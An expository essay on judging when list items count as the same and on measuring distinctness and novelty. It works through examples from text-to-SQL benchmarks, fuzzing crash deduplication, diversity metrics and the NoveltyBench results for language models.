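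A programmer who asks for fifty test cases will run all fifty, but running the same test twice normally finds nothing new. The tests are valuable for what they cover together, and a copy covers nothing extra. The same applies to a request for every bug in a program. Copies are therefore worthless to the programmer because they overlap, whereas they are worthless to the baker and the film viewer because of limits on consumption. Neither reason applies to labels and screws, since the customer uses every one and each does its own job.

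### A checklist of cues

A system has to judge from the request and its surroundings which of these situations it is in. Four kinds of evidence help.

| Cue | Points toward different items | Points toward keeping or making repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the items | Choosing one, or covering as much as possible | Using each one up, or seeing how often something occurs |
| Noun | Names, ideas, reasons, bugs | Copies, labels, rolls, survey answers |
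| Verb | Suggest, brainstorm, find | Print, duplicate, roll, simulate |
| Earlier turns | Rejected items, complaints about repetition | A design already chosen, stated proportions, "repeats are fine" |

The intended use matters most unless the asker has said whether repeats are acceptable. For example, a programmer testing software that merges duplicate records needs some duplicates, even though "Generate fifty customer records" looks like a request for fifty different customers. When the asker hasn't stated a use, it helps to consider what they would do with a second copy of an item.

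Nouns are weaker evidence because many of them can refer to kinds or copies. "Fifty cards" could mean fifty different greetings or fifty printed copies of one greeting. The verb often shows which is meant, since people design greetings but print copies, much as "picked up" and "written by" changed what "three books" counted. Some verbs, including "give", "make" and "generate", fit both meanings.

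The same request can mean different things depending on earlier turns. After a list of bakery names, "ten more" means ten new names, but after a print order it means ten more copies of the same label. Earlier turns can also show that the items come from a fixed source. If an organizer pastes in a guest list that includes two people called Anna and writes, "Print the ten names on badges", a system that removes the second Anna as a duplicate leaves a guest without a badge.

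Sometimes the cues conflict or are missing, so the model has to guess or ask. OpenAI instructs its models not to ask trivial clarifying questions. A question about bakery names would be trivial, because different names suit nearly everyone who asks for them. For a large print order with no artwork attached, the user could answer "One design or ten?" in a few seconds, and the answer could prevent the whole order from being printed wrong.

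## Deciding when two items count as the same

After a system infers that a baker wants ten different names, it still needs a rule for when two names count as the same. Most people who make lists never state such a rule, but programmers often have to, because software can't count a company's customers or a program's bugs without one. Even skilled programmers choose different rules for the same request.

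### From the same characters to the same use

The table below lists five identity criteria, from strict to loose. The two items in each row count as one under that row's criterion, but as two under the criterion in the row above. The pair in the top row would count as two only if each written copy were counted separately.

| Criterion | Two items that count as one | Difference ignored |
|---|---|---|
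| Same characters | "Golden Crust" on line 1 and "Golden Crust" on line 7 | Place in the list |
| Same after normalizing | "Golden Crust" and "golden crust" | Capital letters |
| Same entity | "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" | Choice of name |
| Same method | A bubble sort in Python and a bubble sort in Java | Programming language |
| Same use to the asker | A bubble sort and a merge sort, for someone with twenty numbers to sort | Procedure |

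Comparing items character by character is fast, requires no judgment and gives everyone the same result. It suits passwords, where a single character matters. For most other lists this test is too easy to pass, since it would count ten spellings of two bakery names as ten different names.

Normalizing means converting text to a standard form before comparing it, for example by making everything lowercase and deleting extra spaces. This removes accidental differences with little computation. But somebody has to choose the steps, and any of them can merge items that differ, as when lowercasing makes "Polish" and "polish" identical.

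For most requests for people, places, books or companies, two items should count as the same if they refer to the same entity. Someone who asks for ten novelists doesn't want the same novelist listed under two names. This comparison depends on facts that the text doesn't contain, such as that Mark Twain's real name was Samuel Clemens.

When a request is for ten ways to do something, it makes sense to compare the answers by method. A bubble sort, in any programming language, puts a list in order by repeatedly swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order. A merge sort divides the list in half, sorts each half and combines them. It is hard to decide how much detail belongs to the method. Perhaps only a computer science student would count a bubble sort that stops early when nothing is left to swap as a separate method.

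Comparing usefulness, or functional equivalence, comes closest to why someone asks for many items, but the result depends on what that person needs. The two sorting programs are interchangeable for someone sorting twenty numbers but not for someone sorting a million, because the merge sort is far faster at that size. A person or a model has to judge each pair, and the benchmark NoveltyBench uses a trained classifier to do this.

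Loose criteria can also make the count depend on the order in which items are compared. Suppose a baker finds Golden Crumb too close to both Golden Crust and Garden Crumb, but accepts those two as different names. A system reads the names one at a time and drops any that is too close to one it has kept. If it reads Golden Crumb first, it drops the other two and keeps one name. If it reads either of the others first, it drops Golden Crumb and keeps two. This can't happen when names count as the same only if they match character for character, because two names that both match a third must also match each other.

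A looser criterion usually merges more items, but not always. Two entries on a guest list can both read "Anna" but refer to different people, so a system needs other information, such as an email address, before it can safely delete either entry.

### Writing the inference as a keyword

Text-to-SQL systems use language models to translate ordinary questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. An SQL query keeps repeated rows unless it includes the keyword DISTINCT, so the system has to either include the keyword to remove them or omit it and keep them.

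Suppose a shop's database contains five orders from three customers.

| order_id | customer_id | customer_name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | Anna |
| 2 | 12 | Ben |
| 3 | 11 | Anna |
| 4 | 13 | Anna |
| 5 | 11 | Anna |

The manager asks how many customers placed an order. COUNT(customer_id) gives 5, because it counts one entry per order. COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) gives 3, which is correct. COUNT(DISTINCT customer_name) gives 2, because customers 11 and 13 share a name. DISTINCT corrects the count only when it applies to a column that uniquely identifies customers.

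A request to list the customers who placed an order is less clear. Without DISTINCT, the query returns customer IDs 11, 12, 11, 13, 11. With DISTINCT, it returns 11, 12, 13. A manager who wants to know who is buying needs three rows, but one who wants to check the list against the orders line by line needs five.

Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, encountered this problem while building BIRD, a widely used test of text-to-SQL systems with 12,751 questions. Two annotators independently wrote a query for each question, and experts stepped in when the results differed. Li and colleagues describe whether to use DISTINCT as the most serious ambiguity behind these mismatches. Some annotators, drawing the kind of inference that Grice described, thought that a request for names or cities called for each value only once. Others kept to the wording and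 thought DISTINCT belonged in a query only if the question included a word such as "different". The annotators were database engineers and students who had answered at least nine of ten test questions correctly, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

Li and colleagues reduce the effect of this disagreement by comparing results as sets, which ignore repeats and order. A system that returns 11, 12, 11, 13, 11 gets full credit even if the reference answer is 11, 12, 13. But repeats can still inflate a count. A system that writes COUNT(customer_id) over the same rows returns 5, which doesn't match a reference answer of 3.

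Zhou and Lin (2026), in *ModularSQL*, measured how much this comparison misses by rescoring several systems' answers to 1,532 BIRD questions, requiring every row to appear the right number of times. Scores fell by 3.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In their own run of one system, 1,104 answers were correct as sets, but 95 of those had the wrong number of repeats. Zhou and Lin warn that such errors can inflate totals and clutter dashboards. However, some of the 95 mismatches may reflect an annotator's habit rather than a system's mistake, because the annotators who wrote the reference queries disagreed about DISTINCT.

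Zhou and Lin also tried to repair the queries automatically. Adding DISTINCT to every query with repeats in its result would have corrected 46 answers and spoiled 41. They achieved a net gain of 21 correct answers by adding it only when at least 80 percent of the rows were surplus copies, which often means that the query has combined two tables wrongly. This rule would not change the shop's list, because only two of its five rows, or 40 percent, are surplus.

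They had less success removing DISTINCT where a system had added it needlessly. A cautious rule changed only five queries and corrected three, while a less cautious one corrected 15 answers but made 18 correct ones wrong. The number of duplicate rows in a result is a poor guide to whether the asker wants them, unless nearly all the rows are duplicates.

### Different rules for lists and counts

*KaggleDBQA* (Lee, Polozov and Richardson, 2021) handles unstated DISTINCT differently. Lee and colleagues collected 272 usable questions about eight real databases and wrote the reference queries themselves. They used DISTINCT when the correct answer required it or the user explicitly asked for it, as in "What are titles for each unique entry?" This rule is reasonable, but it works only if the annotator knows whether the correct answer has repeats. Lee and colleagues also point out that a model can't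 know whether duplicate rows will make an answer wrong unless it can access the database's contents.

*BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), a later benchmark in which systems work through questions interactively, makes some questions deliberately unclear by leaving out the word "different". When the reference query contains DISTINCT, it may shorten "Get all different product names" to "Get all product names". It therefore treats the shorter request as ambiguous, though many people would assume that it means each name once.

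In *ROSE*, Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026) present a metric of the same name that treats counts and lists differently. It uses one language model call to judge whether a query answers the question, and a second call can then challenge that verdict using the reference query. Under its instructions, "How many customers placed an order?" unambiguously asks about different customers, so COUNT(customer_id) is wrong. When a question asks for a list of product names, ROSE allows repeats unless the question includes a word such as "different" or "distinct".

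| Rule | List of customers with repeats | Count of 5 instead of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD's scoring | Correct if the reference has the same customers | Wrong if the reference is 3 |
| KaggleDBQA's annotation rule | Depends on what the annotator considers correct | Wrong |
| ROSE | Correct unless the question asks for different customers | Wrong |

Treating lists and counts differently makes sense when a person reads the result. A manager who sees customer 11 three times in a list can ignore the extra rows, but one who sees only the number 5 can't tell that it includes repeats. Tolerating repeats in a list makes less sense when another program uses the result. If the shop sends a letter for every row, customer 11 gets three letters.

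Percentages are harder because either unit can be reasonable. Under ROSE's instructions, a query for the percentage of users who visited by mobile must count each user once, however many visits they made. But the percentage of refunds that came from euro payments can be a share of refunds or of customers. Even "how many" doesn't always call for DISTINCT, since an airline may count a passenger once per flight.

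### Queries that agree only on today's data

Whether two queries count as the same also depends on the data. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) describes a system that generates several interpretations of a question, runs a query for each and discards any interpretation whose results match another's. This is functional equivalence judged on the current database. There is little point in asking the user which interpretation they meant if both currently give the same answer.

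A query that counts the wrong items may give the right number now and a wrong one later, when the data changes. Pei and colleagues discuss the question of how many accounts at a particular branch have running contracts. One system's query counted loans instead of accounts. It gave the right number on the current data, but it would count an account twice if it had two running contracts. The human experts accepted the query and ROSE rejected it. The experts' verdict seems right for someone who needs the number once, but ROSE's is better for a company that will run the query every month.

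*SpotIt* (2025) describes a method that checks whether two queries differ by searching for a small database on which they return different results. In one of its examples, two examination records have the same ID. The system's query counts two and the reference query counts one, because only the reference query includes DISTINCT.

The reference query can also be wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found annotation errors in 52.8 percent of 498 BIRD questions and 62.8 percent of 121 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow, another text-to-SQL benchmark. They don't report what share of these errors involved DISTINCT, but they describe several that did. In four Spider 2.0-Snow questions, the reference query produced extra rows by combining or expanding tables and lacked the DISTINCT that would have removed them.

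Jin and Zhu also corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and rescored 16 systems. For one system, CHESS, 12 answers changed from wrong to right after corrections to the reference query alone. In five of those 12, the annotator had omitted DISTINCT from a count, so at least five of the 100 questions had this error. Comparing results as sets doesn't help here, because a system that correctly answers 3 still fails if the annotator's query returns 5. On two of the five questions, a different system made the same mistake as the annotator and lost credit after the correction.

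Researchers also need a way to decide when two queries count as the same, since many different queries can answer the same question. Pei and colleagues measured how closely several metrics agreed with experts' judgments of 585 queries, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

| A query counts as correct if | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Its characters match the reference after normalizing | 0.5 |
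| Its grammatical structure, or syntax tree, matches | 6.6 |
| Its result matches | 25.6 |
| It answers the question, according to ROSE with OpenAI's o3 model | 80.4 |

Agreement is higher when the criterion depends less on the query's wording and more on its usefulness. The comparison somewhat favors ROSE, because the experts judged whether each query answered the question, which is what ROSE is meant to measure. Pei and colleagues also excluded queries on which two experts disagreed, and those were probably the hardest to judge.

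### Many crashes from one bug

A programmer who asks for every bug in a program faces a similar problem, because testing often reveals crashes rather than the bugs that cause them. Fuzzing, for example, runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and records which ones crash it. If a program has room for a 100-character name but never checks the length, almost any longer name may crash it, so this one bug can produce countless crashing inputs.

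In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), George Klees and colleagues say two inputs reveal the same bug if both crash the program and a single fix, as small as possible, stops both crashes. To apply this definition, they collected 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of cxxfilt, a programming tool whose developers had since fixed most of the bugs. They built 812 later versions, ran every input on each one, and noted which change stopped which crashes. They also checked the relevant changes by hand and split one that contained five separate fixes.

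They then compared the result with two common automatic rules. One compares which parts of the code each input causes to run. The other compares the call stack, the chain of functions active when the program crashed. In this experiment, it used only the last three functions.

| Rule for "the same" | Number of "different" items |
|---|---|
| Same parts of the code run | 57,044 |
| Same last three functions | 595 |
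| Same fix stops the crash | 9 |

Grouping crashes by call stack works much better than the other automatic rule, but it still overstates the number of bugs by a factor of 66. It can also group different bugs together. About 16 percent of the stack patterns occurred with more than one bug, and one rare bug shared all its patterns with other bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per pattern could have discarded every crash it caused.

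Changing the number of functions compared doesn't solve the problem, as an example from the same paper shows. A function called *format* damages some text and passes it to *prepare*, which passes it to *output*, and the program crashes there. Two other functions, *f* and *g*, can each start this chain. Comparing the last three functions correctly counts one bug. A longer comparison counts two, because one crash includes *f* and the other includes *g*. Comparing only the last two would merge this bug with any other that damages the text before it reaches *prepare*. *FirmReBugger* (2026) reports both kinds of error in tests of firmware, the software built into devices.

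Tests of language models still use such rules because they are quick and repeatable. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) gives models 77 tasks. In each task, the model must crash a piece of software in as many distinct ways as it can. A crash's signature consists of the type of fault and up to three function names, and the crash counts only if three runs in a row produce the same signature. The testing software then sends the model a label for the crash, either "new" or "duplicate".

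This task counts items by an explicit rule for when two are the same, and the model gets feedback on each one. But the rule doesn't quite match what a programmer wants. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that one defect can count several times if the program can reach it by different routes, and say that tracing every crash to its cause by hand would be impractical. A model can therefore raise its score without finding another bug, although a cap of three scored crashes per task limits how much.

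Newer methods try to get closer to the underlying cause. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to convert crash reports into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and groups reports whose embeddings are close together. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) presents a system that loses points for duplicate submissions. The system treats two crashes at the same line of code as duplicates. For crashes at different lines, it gives both reports to three language models and merges them if at least two classify them as redundant.

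The system in *PatchIsland* (2026) automates the definition from 2018. After it generates a repair for one crash, it tests the repair on the other queued crashes and groups those that no longer occur. This works only if the repair is narrow, because one that switched off an entire feature would stop every crash in it, including those with unrelated causes.

When a language model identifies duplicates, its instructions must define what counts as one. Under the instructions in *PROBE* (2026), a study of bugs found by coding models, two bug records are duplicates only if they describe the same flaw. Identical code excerpts are not enough, because each excerpt covers a whole function and one function can contain two bugs. Requiring identical text is the strictest test of sameness, but here it would merge bugs that a looser test keeps separate.

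*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study of security flaws, uses instructions that count two findings as the same only if they are the same kind of flaw in the same file and location. If a programmer has copied one faulty length check into five files, this rule gives five findings. That suits the person who has to correct all five files. A criterion based on method would be better for someone who wants to know what kinds of mistakes the team makes, because all five findings show the same mistake.

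The instructions also need to cover doubtful cases. *TianoForge* (2026), which deals with firmware bug reports, counts two reports as duplicates only if they have the same root cause in the same component, and it requires the model to keep them separate when in doubt. Merging two different bugs can leave one of them unfixed, while missing a duplicate means a developer spends some extra time reading. For a baker who wants ten names, dropping doubtful cases makes more sense, because the model can easily come up with another name and a near-copy takes up one of only ten places.

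## Scoring a list for distinctness and novelty

Given a criterion for when two items count as the same, a person or a program can group all the versions of each item in an answer into one class. The number of classes is the simplest measure of distinctness. Search researchers scored lists this way in 2001. Later measures also depend on how often each item occurs, how similar the items are, or what order they come in.

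### Counting different answers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organizes TREC, a series of tests for search systems. In 2001 the organizers added a task with 25 questions, such as "What are 9 novels written by John Updike?" According to NIST's *List Task* (2002), a system could return up to nine titles in any order, and an assessor judged the list as a whole. Another question, quoted in NIST's *QA List Task*, asked for four US cities with a "Shubert" theater. Neither question contains the word "different", but assessors scored the lists as if both did.

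The organizers chose how many answers each question asked for so that the document collection contained at least that many, but no single document did. Systems had to combine answers from several documents and, as NIST's *TREC 2001 QA Track* mentions, detect when two documents gave the same answer. The assessor decided which answers were acceptable and marked one from each group of repeats as distinct. The score, called accuracy, was the number of distinct answers divided by the number the question asked for. If a question asked for nine Updike novels, a list with five different novels, three repeats and one wrong title would score 5/9, or 0.56.

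To stop systems from squeezing several answers into one line, NIST judged only the leftmost answer, according to its *QA List Evaluation*. "China, Russia, Cuba agreed" therefore counted as China, and "China said" on another line was a repeat. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track* reports that by the following year, each line had to contain an answer and nothing else.

Accuracy gives no credit for repeats, but it doesn't penalize them either. A system that finds only five novels loses nothing by filling the other four places with copies. That changed when the organizers dropped the target number and asked for all the answers in the collection. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, gives the formulas. If *D* is the number of distinct correct answers, *N* the number of lines returned and *S* the number of known answers, then

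precision = *D*/*N*, recall = *D*/*S*, and F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the collection mentions ten Updike novels. The nine-line list above then has a precision of 0.56, a recall of 0.50 and an F of 0.53. Recall here is the list's coverage, the share of the valid answers that it contains. Removing the repeats and the wrong title raises precision to 1 and F to 0.67. In 2004 the best system had an average F of 0.62 over 55 questions, and the best run from the tenth-ranked group had an average of 0.125.

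The 2004 test also shows roughly how consistently people mark repeats. Some groups submitted the same lists twice under different names, and the assessors judged each copy separately. The average scores differed for eight of the 15 identical pairs, but never by more than 0.006.

Voorhees describes a list question as shorthand for asking the same factual question many times. A language model can give very different results when asked for a list than when asked the same question repeatedly.

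### Four measures of the same ten answers

Suppose a baker asks a model for one name in each of ten separate calls. It returns Golden Crust four times, Golden Loaf three times, Flour & Salt twice and Rye Smile once, so the distinct count is 4.

The count would also be 4 if Golden Crust had come back seven times and the other names once each. The *effective number* takes these proportions into account. It is the exponential of the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread over its parts. If *p*ᵢ is the share of class *i*,

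effective number = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ).

For shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28 and the effective number is about 3.6, meaning the answers are as varied as 3.6 equally common names would be. A list of seven Golden Crusts and three other names would have an effective number of only 2.6.

Both measures describe the names the baker already has. Before paying for more calls, the baker might want to know how likely another call is to produce a new name. I. J. Good published an estimate of this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of classes seen exactly once, *f*₁, divided by the number of answers. Only Rye Smile occurred once, so the chance that the next answer is new is about 1/10. The reasoning is that if the model could produce many more new names, more of the names so far would have occurred only once.

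In 1984, the statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimate of the total number of classes, including those not yet seen. Ecologists call it Chao1 and use it to estimate how many species live in a place. If *D* is the distinct count and *f*₂ is the number of classes seen exactly twice, the estimate is *D* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). Here that is 4 + 1/2, or 4.5 names. The estimate works best as a minimum.

The next table compares the baker's answers with two other sets of ten.

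| Class sizes | Distinct | Effective number | Chance that the next is new | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 10% | 4.5 |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 3.0 | 20% | 6 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 0% | 4 |

The second set is the least varied but the most promising for someone who plans to ask for more. The third is the most even and has probably run out of new items. A programmer deciding whether to keep testing for bugs needs the last two columns. The first measure is enough for a baker choosing from the names already listed.

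With only ten answers, these two estimates are very rough. If one of the two Flour & Salts had been a new name, the estimated chance of another new name would have been 30 percent, and the Chao1 formula would have divided by zero. A common variant avoids dividing by zero by replacing the added term with *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/(2(*f*₂ + 1)). For the baker's answers, it gives 4 instead of the original formula's 4.5.

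Both estimates also assume that each answer is drawn independently from the same probabilities, which holds for separate calls but not for a single list. A model that lists the five Great Lakes names each one once, so Good–Turing puts the chance that a sixth answer would be new at 100 percent.

### Similar items and ranked lists

So far Golden Crust and Golden Loaf have counted as entirely different, although a baker might think of them as about one and a half names. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extend the effective number to such cases. Their user supplies a function that gives every pair of items a similarity, usually between 0 for nothing in common and 1 for the same. The similarities of *n* items form an *n* × *n* table. Dividing the table by *n* and computing its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that summarize its structure, gives values λᵢ that are never negative and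 add up to 1, as the shares did. The score is

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If the only similarities are 0 and 1, the nonzero eigenvalues for the baker's answers are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is again 3.6. If Golden Crust and Golden Loaf have a similarity of 0.5, the score drops to 3.3. For just two items with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2, so two names with a similarity of 0.5 count as about 1.75 names.

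An older approach averages the dissimilarity of all pairs. Friedman and Dieng object that this average responds less and less as variety grows. For two, four and eight equally common and completely different classes, the average is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while the Vendi Score is 2, 4 and 8. They also found that image generators could produce every category in a labeled dataset and still make less varied images than the dataset contains, which a count of categories would not show.

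The Vendi Score is only as reliable as its similarity function, and it doesn't measure quality. Ten unpronounceable strings of letters could score close to 10, so Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure of quality. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting, *q*, that controls how much common items count. At *q* = 0, the baker's answers score 4, the number of different names. As *q* grows without limit, the score approaches 1/0.4, or 2.5, and depends only on the most repeated name's share of the answers, 0.4. The paper recommends a *q* between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and an infinite *q* for detecting duplicates.

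These scores stay the same if the names are reordered, but someone who reads from the top and stops early benefits from seeing different names first. Search engines have the same problem. Standard measures of search quality judge each document in isolation, according to the lecture slides *Novelty & Diversity* (Max Planck Institute for Informatics, 2014). One such measure, nDCG, gives a relevant document less credit the further down it appears, but it would give ten copies of a relevant page a perfect score.

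Clarke, Kolla and colleagues, in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, introduced a version in 2008 that also reduces the credit for repetition, now known as α-nDCG. If an item at rank *k* gives information that *r* earlier items already gave, its credit is

(1 − α)ʳ / log₂(*k* + 1).

A document with several pieces of information gets credit for each. Repeats get full credit when α = 0 and none when α = 1. A typical setting is 0.5. Before the reduction for rank, the first Golden Crust then scores 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. The final score is the list's total divided by the total for the best possible ranking.

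If ten different names were available, the baker's list would score 0.72 with one of each name first and the repeats later, but 0.64 with all four Golden Crusts first, followed by the Golden Loafs and so on. *A Comparative Analysis of Cascade Measures for Novelty and Diversity* (Soboroff, Clarke and colleagues, 2011) compared several measures of this family and suggested that evaluators also keep reporting other kinds, because those captured things this family missed.

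### NoveltyBench

*NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) applies several of these ideas to language models, using 1,100 prompts that different people would answer differently. The researchers wrote 100 of them in four categories: random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many valid answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing and opinions. The other 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o picked out the prompts that allowed varied answers, and in a check of 100 prompts, its judgments matched a person's on 85.

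The researchers sent each prompt to a model ten times, in separate calls at a temperature of 1. They counted answers as repeats if they were functionally equivalent, such as two stories with the same plot but different character names. They labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100.

The classifier's accuracy is given as 79 percent in the main text and 71 percent in the appendix, so it misjudged between 21 and 29 of the 100 test pairs. Such errors can accumulate as the benchmark sorts answers into classes. It takes the answers one at a time and compares each with a randomly chosen member of every existing class. The answer joins the first class whose member the classifier judges equivalent, or starts a new class if there is none. If nine different answers are already in separate classes, a tenth different answer has nine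 chances to join one by mistake. If the classifier had an independent 20 percent chance of misjudging each pair, ten completely different answers would score about 5.5 on average, and ten equivalent answers about 2.0. Real errors are unlikely to be so evenly spread, since nearly identical texts are easy to recognize, but they probably still move extreme scores toward the middle.

The first of the benchmark's two scores, distinct*ₖ*, is the number of classes among *k* answers. The second, utility*ₖ*, also takes account of quality and order:

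utility*ₖ* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *pᵏ*) × Σ *pⁱ*⁻¹ × newᵢ × *u*ᵢ, summed from *i* = 1 to *k*.

Here newᵢ is 1 if answer *i* starts a new class and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and *u*ᵢ is the answer's quality from 1 to 10, as estimated by a separate model. The user's patience, *p*, is the probability that they ask for another answer after each one. Zhang and colleagues set *p* to 0.8. If *p* were 0, the score would be just the quality of the first answer.

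If each of the baker's names had a quality of 8, ten different names would give a utility of 8. The actual answers would give 5.3 if the four different names came first, but 3.1 if identical names were grouped together, starting with the Golden Crusts. The distinct score is 4 in either order.

The researchers tested 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cohere and Meta. The table shows eight of them, from least to most varied. A number followed by B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

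| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Larger models in a family often gave less varied answers, but the largest Llama scored higher for variety than the 70B version, and GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o mini (2.65). The smallest Llama gave the largest number of distinct answers of any model, but its utility was below GPT-4o's because many of those answers were poor.

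All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the table doesn't cover newer ones. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) describes PRISM, a method that wraps around an existing model to vary its context. PRISM raised the distinct score of every model tested. GPT-4o mini's score rose by 28 percent, which would mean about 3.4 distinct answers in ten if it started from 2.65. Other researchers test newer models with different measures. *AlienBench* (2026), for example, tests Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra for structural novelty.

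For a human comparison, eight of the NoveltyBench researchers each answered the 100 prompts they had written. They regard the variety in their answers as roughly a lower bound on human variety, because they all worked or studied at the same institution. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars. The paper prints five GPT-4o answers to the same prompt, and all five recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid.

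The researchers then asked Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro for eight answers to each of these prompts, in four ways:

- *Resampling* repeated the same prompt in separate calls.
- *Paraphrasing* reworded the prompt for each call.
- A *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, told the model to give each user a novel answer.
- *In-context regeneration* kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one.

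Paraphrasing and the system prompt helped only slightly. With in-context regeneration, all three models gave answers roughly as varied as the human ones, and the answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro had higher utility than the human ones.

The comparison is between eight people and one model asked eight times. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single person asked repeatedly about the best car would probably give the same answer each time, and that users may want a model to be equally consistent. Their benchmark doesn't measure how much variety users want.

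A count of distinct classes is the wrong score for dice and surveys, where evaluators need to compare the proportions with the right ones. Ten rolls of the 20-sided die in the die prompt would contain about eight different numbers on average if the die were fair, so a model that never repeated a number would score 10, higher than a fair die. The count can also hide a lopsided spread. Five of GPT-4o's rolls in the paper were 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13, which include four different numbers, but a fair die would land between 13 and 17 five times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts.

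### What the items are new to

The simplest novelty score is the share of distinct items missing from a record of known items. If the baker rejected Golden Crust last week, three of the four names are new and novelty is 0.75.

Chemists score computer-generated molecules this way. One task in *ReproBAIT* (2026), a test in which coding agents build biological AI tools, calls for 100,000 new drug-like molecules. Uniqueness is the number of distinct molecules divided by the number of valid ones, and novelty is the share of those distinct molecules that the supplied data don't contain. *Into the Unknown*, a review of computational searches for materials, cautions that "novelty" in this field usually means absence from a model's training data. A molecule that chemists have known for decades could therefore count as novel.

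The scores also depend on how a program compares items. Chemists often write molecules as text in a notation called SMILES, in which both CCO and OCC stand for ethanol. *Llamol* measures novelty by comparing these strings directly and warns that this misses matches when the same molecule is written another way. ReproBAIT avoids this problem when measuring uniqueness by first converting each molecule to a standard form.

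Recommender researchers often define novelty relative to popularity. If *p*(*i*) is the share of users who have already watched film *i*, its novelty is −log₂ *p*(*i*). A film that half of all users have watched scores 1, and one that 1 in 1,024 has watched scores 10. A list's novelty is the average of its films' scores. This method requires no information about the person asking, but it can therefore give high scores to obscure horror films that a horror fan has already seen.

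For novelty relative to a person's history, one can score an item 1 if the history doesn't contain it and 0 if it does. A graded version uses the distance to the most similar item in the history:

novelty(*i*) = the smallest value of 1 − similarity(*i*, *j*) over all items *j* in the history.

After the baker has rejected Golden Crust, Goldencrust gets full marks under the first rule and almost none under the second. At TREC, human assessors accounted for personal history. Each series of questions in 2004 ended with a request for other interesting facts about the topic, and Voorhees explains that assessors credited only facts that the earlier questions and answers had not covered.

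*Toward Controllable Catalyst Inverse Design via Large-Scale Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) uses distance to measure both uniqueness and novelty. Uniqueness is the distance from each generated catalyst to the nearest other one in the same set, and novelty is the distance to the nearest one in the original data. The paper reports the share of catalysts within each of many distances, which avoids having to pick a single cutoff.

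An evaluator can also compare a list with other systems' answers. *GENIE* (2026) scores a model's answers for novelty against 3,404 answers from 21 models. This comparison would reveal if a thousand bakers were all receiving the same ten names.

Newness to the world is the hardest kind to establish, because no record is complete. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) describes a test for programs that judge whether a research idea is new. The researchers took 100 papers from a 2026 machine learning conference and rewrote each as four proposals, each disguising the original more heavily than the last. A good program should reject a proposal when the original paper is in the collection it searches, and accept it when the researchers have removed that paper. The test uses a known collection, so passing doesn't prove that a program can recognize ideas that are new to science.

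### High scores from tiny changes

Someone who knows the scoring rule can often score well with worthless items. A list of ten names that differ only in the town, such as Golden Crust Leeds, Golden Crust York and Golden Crust Hull, has ten distinct names and an effective number of 10 under exact matching. If every pair has a similarity of 0.9, the list's Vendi Score is only 1.6.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues used molecules to demonstrate the problem in the 2019 paper *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*. Their generator, AddCarbon, picks a known molecule at random and inserts one carbon atom at a random place in its SMILES text. It keeps the result if it is a valid molecule that isn't in the training data. For example, it can change CCO (ethanol) to CCCO (propanol).

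They ran it on GuacaMol, a standard benchmark for molecule generators. The table gives some of the results from *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, which summarizes their work. The random sampler copies molecules from the training data. The LSTM is a neural network that writes SMILES one character at a time.

| Generator | Valid | Unique | Novel | Resemblance to known molecules |
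|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampler | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.929 |
| LSTM | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.913 |
| AddCarbon | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.871 |

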